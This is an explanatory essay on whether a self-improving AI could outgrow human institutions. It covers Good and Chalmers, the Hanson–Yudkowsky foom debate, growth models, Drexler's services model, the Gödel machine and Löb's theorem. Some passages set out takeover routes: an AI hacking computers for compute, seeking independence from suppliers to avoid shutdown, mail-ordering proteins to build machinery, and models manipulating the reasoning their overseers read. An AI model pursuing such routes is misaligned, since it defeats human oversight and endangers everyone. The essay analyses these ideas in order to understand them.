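# Could a self-modifying AI operate beyond human institutions, and what would oversight of it mean?

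## What it would mean for an AI to work above the human system

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, and the new version is then better at making the next improvement. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes the end point as an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and adds that "we are not there yet".

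Many people who write about this loop expect a system that rewrites its own code on fast hardware to produce each version sooner than the last. At some point, they expect, it will stop working inside the human institutions that give permission, supply resources and assign responsibility, such as companies, courts, markets, regulators and states. The phrase "above the human system" has no settled meaning in AI research, and it combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

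### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the reasoning behind this picture. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

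That argument doesn't mention institutions, but Good did not expect the explosion to sweep them away. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already described the route: build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it its own construction, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. His guess for the date was 1978. He wanted there to be, eventually, only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. His famous 1965 passage says the machine is the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* People often drop this condition, as the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) does in *The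 Singularity* by ending the quotation one clause early.

In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists this line among the early statements of the idea. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes one remedy Turing mentioned that year: "turning off the power at strategic moments".

Goldstein (2026) gives a current version of this view in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Goldstein expects self-modification to cut the time between innovations from months to seconds, thinks the rewritten system may be "mathematically illegible" to its operators, and concludes that human control could disappear. Goldstein overstates some of the evidence, writing that Claude came to run its own operating code 52 times faster within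 eleven months. Anthropic measured how far Claude could speed up a separate program that trains a small AI model, with the goal and the correctness checks fixed in advance. The article is still a fair example of the view, and Goldstein moves from speed to illegibility to loss of control as though each led to the next.

### Five claims in one picture

Pulled apart, the picture contains five claims about a system:

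1. Speed: it acts faster than people can respond.
2. Understanding: people cannot follow what it does.
3. Supply: it needs no chips, power, money or labour from human organisations.
4. Authority: nobody's permission binds it, so an order from someone entitled to give one makes no difference to what it does.
5. Accountability: nobody answers for it. No identifiable person or body has to explain what happened and bear the consequences.

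An ordinary machine can already be beyond any human institution in the first sense, speed. A protective relay on a power line trips a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second of a fault, long before an engineer could reach a switch. The relay is not beyond human institutions in the other four senses, because engineers chose its settings and can read them, the utility powers it and can remove it, and the utility has to answer for it when it fails.

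An opaque AI can also operate within ordinary human institutions. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) writes that AI is "grown more than designed" and that no description people can fully understand captures its overall behaviour. OpenAI still owns these systems and decides who may use them. Fortune (2026) reports that the company says its people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy.

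Of the ways an AI could be independent of people, independence in supply has the clearest test. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra defined a "self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, with all their physical infrastructure, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. That would require power stations, chip factories, quartz mines, and robots to run and repair them. Cotra also thinks AI systems might take over the world, and keep control of it, while still relying on people for key physical tasks. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who doubts most of Cotra's timeline, accepts that one AI model could in theory make every high-level decision for a society while people wearing cameras and earpieces followed its instructions. Such a system would be beyond human authority but would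 still depend on people for physical work.

Authority and accountability can also exist without each other. A system might ignore every instruction while its owner still had to pay for the damage. Or it might obey instructions that came from so many people, each contributing a small part, that it would be unfair to blame any of them.

Good's argument is about how capable machines might become at designing machines. It doesn't establish any of the five claims, because a machine of any capability could in principle sit in a building that the United Nations controls. Each claim needs a further premise about how people would connect the machine to the world and what it would then do.

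### Contradiction, feasibility and likelihood

Someone who rejects the idea of an AI working above the human system may mean that it makes no sense, that physics and economics rule it out, or just that it probably won't happen. Each objection requires different evidence.

Chalmers has done the most careful work on whether AI could far exceed human intelligence. He calls a machine AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it exceeds that human by at least as much as the human exceeds a mouse. Suppose the first AI+, AI₁, is more intelligent than its maker by a margin δ, and every AIₙ can build an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. Then by induction the series never stops, and if enough steps of δ add up to the distance required, some member of it is AI++. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases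 in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

The thesis involves no contradiction, but it could easily be false, because each round of self-improvement may yield less than the last. Chalmers considers a case where a 10% gain in one generation produces only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if the machine redesigned itself forever, its total improvement would level off at about 21%. With a steady 10% per generation, 49 generations would give more than a hundredfold gain. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives a more familiar example of diminishing gains. If a programmer runs a program that speeds up other programs on its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and soon nothing.

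An argument can also be logically consistent but reach a physically impossible conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in 1996 that once AIs as able as people design the chips, computing speed would double after two years, then after one more, then after six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Infinite speed is physically impossible, but Chalmers replies that the physical limits probably lie far above human level, so a finite version of the argument still holds. He also points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, so either could happen without the other.

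Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", which include disasters, a lack of motivation and active prevention. Regulators practice active prevention, and so does a company board that refuses to approve the next training run. The best-known formal version of the argument therefore assumes that institutions don't intervene, and gives no reason to think they couldn't.

Whether an AI could work above the human system depends mostly on whether it could supply itself without people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never comes. Both forecasts are personal judgements. Lee thinks the obstacle is robot bodies, especially hands, and the cost of repairing a machine whose elbow motor wears out in a week. Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly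 by their AI, which she expects to improve. Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He suspects the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge exists only in workers' heads. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general learner could recover the rest by trial and error. Her answer depends on human companies first automating much of the work that AI would need to do without people.

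The remaining question is how likely the explosion is. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for it rests on implausible assumptions about growth. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper gives the example of the number of transistors in the best circuits, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, though nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. On problems such as chess and protein folding, exponential gains in hardware produced only linear gains in performance. This is decent evidence about what people gained from better chips, but weaker evidence about AI systems that also look for better algorithms, as they now do at AI companies. Based on OpenAI's internal results, Pachocki has "a strong expectation" that the present pace could be sustained into recursive self-improvement. He has an obvious stake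 in the matter, although he uses the forecast to argue for slowing down.

### What a system can modify

The phrase "rewrites its own code" is vague, because most of what a modern AI system does comes from its weights rather than from code. Weights are the numbers inside a trained neural network that determine how it responds. The model runs inside a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that both outsiders and the system itself can inspect and edit the scaffold, which makes it the most concrete place for self-modification.

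A system with frozen weights may still improve a great deal as its scaffold changes. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that any fixed set of weights has a maximum quality that no scaffold can exceed, but warns against taking comfort from this limit. New scaffolds can keep widening the range of programs within the model's reach, and gains need not level off until that widening stops.

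If an AI changes itself enough, nothing of the original may remain. Yampolskiy asks what "self" would then refer to, and suggests that such a system is really trying to create a different system that is better at the same goals. A successor is the changed or newly built system that takes over from the one that made it.

Depth matters more than quantity. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, separates three targets, and the standard formula for training a neural network happens to contain all of them:

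θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

θ stands for the weights, L is the loss, which measures how badly the network is doing, ∇L is the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and η sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. The shallowest change alters θ, a rule that directly governs behaviour. A deeper one alters the procedure for changing rules, for example by replacing the whole update step with one that learns faster. The deepest alters L, the standard by which the system judges changes. Koch proposes giving the system new tasks to distinguish a changed rule from a changed procedure. If only a rule has changed, the system behaves differently but learns much as before, whereas a changed procedure alters how it learns across all the new tasks.

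Whether any of this counts as self-modification depends on what is considered part of the system. A model trained by an outside program has not changed itself, but if the model and the training program are treated as one system, that system has. Koch insists that defining the system more broadly changes what is being discussed and gives the model no new power. When a company announces that its AI "improves itself", the system it is describing may include several hundred employees as well as the model.

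If an AI changes its own standard for what counts as an improvement, something has to approve the new standard. If the old standard is used to approve it, the old one in a sense still governs. If a third standard is used, someone must say what it is and where it came from. Koch finds no uncontroversial case of an AI system revising its own standard, and even the programs that rewrite themselves today take their standards from outside. Chen and colleagues reach a similar result from a survey of 1,250 papers. Nearly all of the papers study improvement against a fixed external test, with people auditing the outcome, although AI companies publish only part of what they do. Institutions should watch who sets the standard, because a company that sets the test decides what counts as better, even if nobody there reads the new code.

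### The four parts of oversight

Oversight of an AI system means seeing what it does, understanding it, being able to stop or correct it, and holding someone responsible for it. People often have one of these without the next. Engineers can read and change every weight in a network without knowing what the network will do as a result. To see and understand what a model does, OpenAI mainly reads the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. A person can use Turing's power switch to stop a machine without understanding the machine at all. No other remedy works without that understanding, so it matters a great deal whether a system has its own power stations, which would make the switch useless.

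Speed weakens a different part of oversight, the ability to stop the system. A fast system may leave a complete, legible record, and its owner may accept full responsibility, but the action is over by the time anyone reads the record. Holding someone accountable is the most robust of the four parts, because it can work after the others have failed. A court can order a company to pay for something that nobody at the company saw, understood or could have stopped, as long as the court can still find the company and the company still has something to lose.

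## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate: can one AI outgrow the economy around it?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about what would happen once an AI could improve itself. They published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean one AI suddenly becoming, over weeks or hours, far smarter than anything else and soon doing work that would take people decades.

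Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster. Hanson expected the growth to spread across many firms and machines that trade with one another, while Yudkowsky expected most of it to happen inside a single system. Their debate is still the fullest argument over independence in supply, because a system that outgrows the world economy has to stop needing what others sell.

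### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool. Some tools can be used to improve each other in a loop. Better chips, for example, run better design software, which engineers use to design better chips. UberTool has found a set of tools with short, strong loops and plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improvement. It sells a few minor patents but keeps the main advances to itself until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would persuade them, as investors, that the plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

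Robin Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come close to testing whether tools that improve tools could carry a small group far ahead of everyone else. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan for using computers to strengthen human thinking, including the thinking that goes into building better computers. His team then built much of what he had described. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

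Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had been too weak. He argued that a word processor helps with the visible part of writing, but most of the work happens in brain circuits that the tool doesn't improve. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, a tool he expected to give a 20% improvement would give only 2%. People could type up their ideas faster but were no better at having them, so little of the gain fed into the next round of improvement. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron releases in a pile of uranium. The reaction grows if k is 1.0006 and dies out if k is 0.9994. He thought the equivalent number for Engelbart's loop was far below 1.

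Relying on outside progress further reduces what a firm gains from improving itself. A firm that creates only 1% of the progress it uses, and buys or copies the rest, gains just half a percent when its own researchers become 50% more productive. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that an UberTool staffed by people would fail for this reason. He thought the result would change if UberTool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the rest of the world's intellectual work.

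A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Recursion, Magic* asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as "recursive", when many past inventions had also opened up new things for people to improve. That's a fair complaint about the word, but Yudkowsky later offered a test that doesn't depend on it, which is to change the input and see how much the rate of progress changes. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had been given computers from ten years in the future, the time they took to double computing power would have fallen from 18 months to perhaps 17. But if the engineers were themselves software running on Intel's chips, chips 64 times faster would make them work 64 times faster. AI companies can now run a version of this test by measuring how much a better model speeds up their research, as Anthropic has begun to do.

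### The price of self-sufficiency

Hanson had made his general case nine years before the debate, in *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999). He accused futurists of imagining systems that need unrealistically little from the rest of the world. Small tribes lived in autarky, or self-sufficiency, for most of human history, he suggested, and people still picture the future that way. Modern wealth comes instead from specialists who get better at their work by being near each other, and the gain is so large that it pays to ship parts around the planet. One of his examples was the space colony that lives off its own mass and energy. Hardly anyone wants a self-sufficient colony under the sea or in Antarctica, even though either would be easier to build than one in space.

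Hanson also considered nanotechnology's "genie" factory, a refrigerator-sized machine that could assemble any product atom by atom. He estimated that manufacturing made up about 15% of GDP and its machinery about 5%. Control over atoms would probably by itself make only the machinery cheap. To save the rest of the cost, the factory would also have to handle its own quality control, waste and errors, which would require AI far beyond any that existed then.

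Hanson called the AI version of the dream a "local singularity" and said it requires two things. Progress in one field must depend only on advances in that field, which a small group can keep producing at will. That progress alone must also be enough to let the group take over everything else. He knew of no technology in history that met both conditions.

Hanson conceded that a high degree of autarky is physically possible, but claimed that few would choose it because connected systems would stay well ahead of isolated ones, even as both became more capable. This argument is weaker for a system that has reason to fear its suppliers than for one that aims to be rich. Countries pay extra to produce weapons and food at home because a foreign seller might cut them off, and Hanson mentioned in 2008 that politics sometimes pushes production home for this reason. An AI that expected people to switch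 it off might likewise choose independence, even if that meant falling behind connected systems.

Yudkowsky agreed with more of this than one might expect. He wrote that Engelbart still had to get hardware from Intel and power from the electric company. Engelbart therefore depended on how well his suppliers did and could not improve anything they made. Yudkowsky guessed that if someone sent a modern computer back to 1950, its new owners could not use it to take over the world, even if they were the Soviet government, because the power of computing depends on a supply chain of chip factories. A nanofactory that could copy itself and build its own solar cells would be much more dangerous. But that ability would probably develop gradually, since a machine that makes 99% of itself may still have to buy one expensive chip.

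### Yudkowsky's case for a local explosion

Three of Yudkowsky's posts explain why he nevertheless expected one system to pull ahead. In "Recursive Self-Improvement" he imagines programmers asking an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI uses such an algorithm itself, so it can install the new one. People have never been able to improve themselves this way. Science changed their knowledge and research methods but left their brains as they were, and Yudkowsky argued that under those conditions knowledge grew exponentially or a little faster. Once research also improves the researcher, he argued, progress should either fizzle out or explode. He compared anything in between to flying through a keyhole, because it would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

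Yudkowsky drew his evidence partly from evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so natural selection had apparently not run into steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Hanson answered that a factor of four was far from enough to show this. He also complained that Yudkowsky relied on new, untested concepts, while hundreds of economists had spent decades checking growth theory against data. Yudkowsky replied that the same historical data fit many theories that make different predictions about what happens when research becomes cheap. Both complaints are reasonable, and neither man could answer the other's with the evidence available in 2008.

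"Hard Takeoff" describes how an AI could improve itself faster by acquiring more computing power. The AI might calculate that its planned improvements would take fifty years. It could then break into poorly defended computers across the internet, or earn money to rent more machines. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it improve only ten times as fast, fifty years would become five. Break-ins on this scale would put the AI beyond human authority, but it would still depend on utilities for electricity and on people to replace computers that broke down.

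In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky considers whether AIs would trade improvements with each other. The AI programs of 2008 had such different designs that they could not exchange what they had learned. He expected this to continue, which would make it much easier for an AI to improve its own code than to sell the improvement to an AI with a different design. Gains would therefore stay with the AI that made them. He added a second argument in case he was wrong. If AIs did trade improvements freely, people still could not install them, and humanity would be like a country in which no one can invest. This argument replaces the claim that a single AI outgrows the economy with the claim that an economy of AIs outgrows people. It doesn't assume autarky, so Hanson's essay doesn't answer it.

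Hanson answered that worry by arguing that computer emulations of human brains would probably arrive before other kinds of AI, and that they would not exterminate people, mainly because doing so would threaten the property rights and other institutions that kept the peace among the emulations. On trade, he predicted that AI designs would converge. New technologies usually begin in many styles and then settle on a few standards, and groups that share a standard then improve faster than those that don't.

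A later review of the debate's predictions, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, finds Hanson clearly right about convergence. AI researchers settled on neural networks and largely on a single design, the transformer, so an improvement to it helps with speech, language and images. People can also merge two networks with a common ancestor by averaging their weights. Yudkowsky did better in expecting AI to come before brain emulation and in dismissing Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson had found promising.

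The most important finding for supply in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* is that the computing power, or compute, used for machine learning doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, and nearly all the progress depended on it. In 2008 Yudkowsky had suspected that a mind roughly as able as a human could run on a desktop computer of the day, or even on one from 1996. An AI that small would need little from suppliers except electricity, but one that needs whole buildings full of specialised chips has many suppliers, who can notice it being developed. Yudkowsky could still be right about the minimum, because the hardware that today's methods need is only an upper limit on what better methods would need.

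### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could describe a self-improving AI with an equation, and Hanson thought that the equations Yudkowsky did write left out what even the simplest growth models contain. A very simple one still shows what they were arguing about. Let A be the ability of an AI that puts all its effort into improving itself, and let the rate of improvement depend on A:

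dA/dt = Aʳ, with A(0) = 1

The exponent r measures the returns on reinvestment. If r is 1, an AI twice as able improves twice as fast, as with compound interest. If r is 0.5, doubling its ability makes it improve only about 41% faster, and if r is 1.5 it improves nearly three times as fast. The solution is A = eᵗ when r is 1, and A = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1 − r)) otherwise.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
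|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| t = 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| t = 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

At t = 1, someone with rough measurements might not be able to tell which curve they were on. By t = 1.9, the third system is about a hundred times as capable as the first. The infinity at t = 2 is not physically real, and neither is the one in Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast.

The equation supports Yudkowsky on explosions but not on the keyhole. Across the wide range of r between 0 and 1, growth continues indefinitely, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A true standstill requires something the equation leaves out, such as a fixed stock of possible improvements that runs out. Only a constant doubling time requires a coincidence, because r must be exactly 1.

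Economists get r from a model of research. In the version that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses, A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) · E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Suppose AI does the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in step with A. Substituting this into the model gives dA/dt = cA^r, where c is a constant and r = λ − β + 1. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. Many papers instead report the ratio λ/β and also call it r. The ratio and the exponent pass 1 at the same point but otherwise differ.

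The values in the 2026 paper come from earlier work by Whitfill, who put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. That makes the exponent 1.39, and each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take just under four years. This is fast, but the first year or two would be slow enough for a government to notice. The calculation assumes that compute and data never run short.

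Other estimates are less definite. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that detailed records of software progress are rare, though computer chess has some. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* compares estimates of the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges are wide and fall on both sides of 1, and the measures of research effort and progress are poor. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, is more confident, and argues from the same kind of evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive but strong enough that developers should prepare for an explosion. It also cites a survey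 in which the median AI researcher put the chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level machine intelligence at 20%.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* forecasts that once AI takes over AI research, software progress will first jump to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. It then gives about a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating, at least for a while. The paper presents this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose exact numbers deserve little confidence. Together these papers suggest that acceleration is somewhat more likely than not. They can't support a stronger conclusion, because the estimates of λ and β come from years when people did the research, and nobody knows whether either will stay the same when AI does it.

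Compute is the biggest omission, and it connects the mathematics to Hanson's point about suppliers. An explosion driven only by software has to happen on a fixed stock of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the outcome depends on σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. When σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and an explosion still requires λ to exceed β. When σ is below 1, a million extra AI researchers mostly wait for the same chips. An explosion then requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research goes on, and a constant number of human researchers could have set one off without any AI. Whitfill's β of 1.01 is far above zero. When σ is exactly 1, his figures would allow an explosion only if compute carried less than about 28% of the weight in research.

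The AI researcher Paul Christiano later took up Hanson's side of the argument. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it, so world output should double over a four-year period before it doubles in a single year. His order of events has held so far, since AI that speeds up parts of research is already in use. Yudkowsky doubted that economic statistics would give early warning of AI's progress. Governments can delay visible AI products such as self-driving cars for years by withholding approval, but research inside a laboratory needs no such approval.

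### Drexler's alternative

In Yudkowsky's picture, fast improvement comes from a single self-transforming mind. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose nanotechnology Hanson had used as an example of autarky, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that fast improvement doesn't require such a mind. Companies make AI through research and development, which consists of many separate tasks. AI can take over these tasks one by one, and the technology improves faster as it does. One program might propose a training method while another tests it and a third trains the next model. If AI took over every task, the whole cycle would run without human labour, and no program in it would have to rewrite itself.

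Drexler calls automated research the direct path to an intelligence explosion, and says that self-transforming agents have "no natural role" in it. He expects the technology to produce a growing range of services, including the development of new ones. He also expects that by the time anyone can easily build a powerful self-modifying agent, superhuman services will already do whatever the agent might have done, so there will be less reason to build one. Agents can still exist in this scheme as products of the research process.

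Drexler distinguishes between people taking part in research, guiding it and monitoring it. People who took part would slow it down, but those who guide and monitor can work outside the central loop, examining its results and deciding how to apply them while basic research runs at full speed. This arrangement depends on the monitors being able to understand the results. Drexler doesn't consider the arrangement safe by default, and warns that the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

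Drexler has a good answer to the idea that one mind could outgrow the world, but a weaker answer to the idea that one firm could. A single company could own all of the research services and keep the results to itself, much as UberTool planned to. It might then pull far ahead of its competitors without a self-rewriting agent.

### If people still supply the chips and the power

Even if human-run firms keep making the chips and generating the electricity, software could improve very quickly, provided σ is high enough, because that calculation already assumes a fixed stock of chips. The system could also still be impossible to understand.

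UberTool's plan does much worse. Hanson listed interdependence among the factors that keep competitors close together. When firms buy inputs from each other, the winner's suppliers share in its gains. An AI company that could undercut every other industry would still have to bid against its rivals for chips. The chipmakers could raise their prices and would have good reason to keep selling to everyone. The AI company might become the richest in history and still depend on its suppliers for everything it did.

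Suppliers can also refuse to sell, but only if they know what they are supplying and are willing to stop. Hanson pointed out that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it is for an AI to build what it needs in secret. Yudkowsky replied that a clever enough AI would have excuses and bribes ready. He argued that it might need only a few custom proteins, ordered online from a laboratory that delivers within 72 hours, and could use them to build its own molecular machinery. Hanson found it extreme to suppose that a week-old computer could turn mail-order proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

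Very small self-copying factories would let an AI bypass more mines, factories and power stations than any other route in the debate, so the case that one AI could outgrow the economy depends heavily on them. Living cells prove that such factories can exist, but not that anyone could design a new kind and have it work without a long series of failed experiments. Yudkowsky had criticised Drexler's own designs on this point, because they relied on the assumption that a broken part always fails visibly, at once and without side effects.

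Robots are a slower way for an AI to stop depending on people, and Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when robots could do all the necessary work. Partial automation helps less than it seems to, because the steps people still do limit the speed of the whole process, an effect engineers call Amdahl's law. Hanson also noted that automated production doesn't have to be local. One group could specialise in automating one stage and ship parts to another group that had automated the next. If every stage were automated, machines could survive without people, but as a network that trades rather than as a single AI. Hanson would then have been right about how the machine economy is organised, even if Yudkowsky was right that it would leave people behind.

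Robots would also have to keep up with the software. For his thought experiment about engineers who run on their own chips, Yudkowsky had to assume that robotics improved as fast as computing. He accepted that if hands and sensors were the limit, they would set the pace of progress. Building power stations and chip factories takes years and is hard to hide. Hanson remarked that if a takeoff lasted two years and people noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

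## The Gödel machine: can a program trust its own rewrite?

An AI that improves itself has to decide which changes to keep. In Yudkowsky's example from 2008, an AI writes a better algorithm for storing its memories and installs it. The example doesn't explain how the AI could know that the new version is better, or that it will still pursue the same goal after a thousand more changes.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. If such a program could trust its own proofs, it would not need an engineer to approve its changes. In studying whether it could, researchers have learned a good deal about what a human approver can know.

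### How the machine works

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. The machine also stores axioms that describe its initial code, how each hardware instruction changes its memory, what its makers know about the environment, and the reward for each event. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits read 11. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, since a program can print its own code.

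The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that generate proofs. Each can read any part of the memory, including the searcher's own code, and can propose a replacement program called *switchprog*.
2. These small programs can extend a proof only by valid steps, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference. A finished proof therefore needs no separate verification.
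3. A checking routine looks at the last line of the proof. It is looking for a "target theorem", which has the form u(switch at time t₁) > u(keep searching at time t₁). Here u is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, and t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking takes time.
4. If the routine finds a target theorem before t₁ has passed, it hands control to *switchprog*, which may rewrite everything, including the searcher. Otherwise the search goes on.

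The proof only has to establish which utility is higher, not the exact value of either. If a change doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine may be able to prove it worthwhile without calculating how much reward it will bring. Schmidhuber also imagines a household machine with an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and shops that close at 8.30. It can prove that it should leave now and work out the best route later.

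Schmidhuber's optimality theorem applies to every rewrite the machine makes in this way. If the utility function can be written formally and the axioms are consistent, starting *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. This follows because the option of waiting already includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so a proof that switching beats waiting accounts for all of them. The machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one, unless taking the small one now is better.

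A rewrite is "optimal" here only relative to what the machine would otherwise have gone on to do, and a machine with weak axioms might never find a rewrite at all. The guarantee also requires the axioms to be true, since consistent axioms can still be false. A machine with a false axiom about its environment could prove that a harmful rewrite was an improvement, and then make it.

### Why it has stayed theoretical

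The initial searcher tries every possible proof-generating program, giving each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If a successful program is 100 bits long, the search takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, times as long as running that program alone. The machine can replace this searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher first has to find the proof that justifies the replacement.

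Today's AI systems search for proofs much more efficiently than this, so search time is less of an obstacle than it was in 2003. Supplying the axioms is harder. A Gödel machine that ran a business would need formal statements about customers and competitors that were true and strong enough to prove that one program would earn more than another. Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can express uncertainty, for example by assuming only that the environment follows some unknown distribution from a given set. That's correct, but the larger the set, the less the machine can prove about what a rewrite will do.

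Some good rewrites have no proof. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. He thinks this shouldn't worry anyone, since people couldn't prove those improvements either. But people often make improvements without proof, by trying them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the best-known program to borrow the machine's name, replaces proof with testing. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, also only approximates the original design.

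### Löb's theorem and the successor

The hardest objection concerns what a system can prove about its own proofs. It would remain even if the search required no computation and the axioms were perfect.

Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". One would expect T to be able to prove □φ → φ, that is, "if T proves φ, then φ is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it almost never can:

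If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In words, if T cannot prove φ, it also cannot prove that its proof of φ would be trustworthy. The result follows from Gödel's theorem that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and we add "φ is false" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged theory can prove that T does not prove φ, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must therefore be inconsistent. So T contradicts "φ is false", which means T proves φ.

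In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to a program that builds its own successor. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action achieves its goal G. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The agent can reason that if its successor does some action b, then T proves "b achieves G". To approve the successor, it must also infer from the existence of that proof that b does achieve G. By Löb's theorem, T supports that inference only if the agent can already prove that b achieves G.

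The agent would therefore have to check every action the successor might take, before building it. This defeats the purpose, because a successor is worth building when it will find actions its maker would not have. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require any solution to let an agent trust its successor for general reasons, without predicting what the successor will do. They call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

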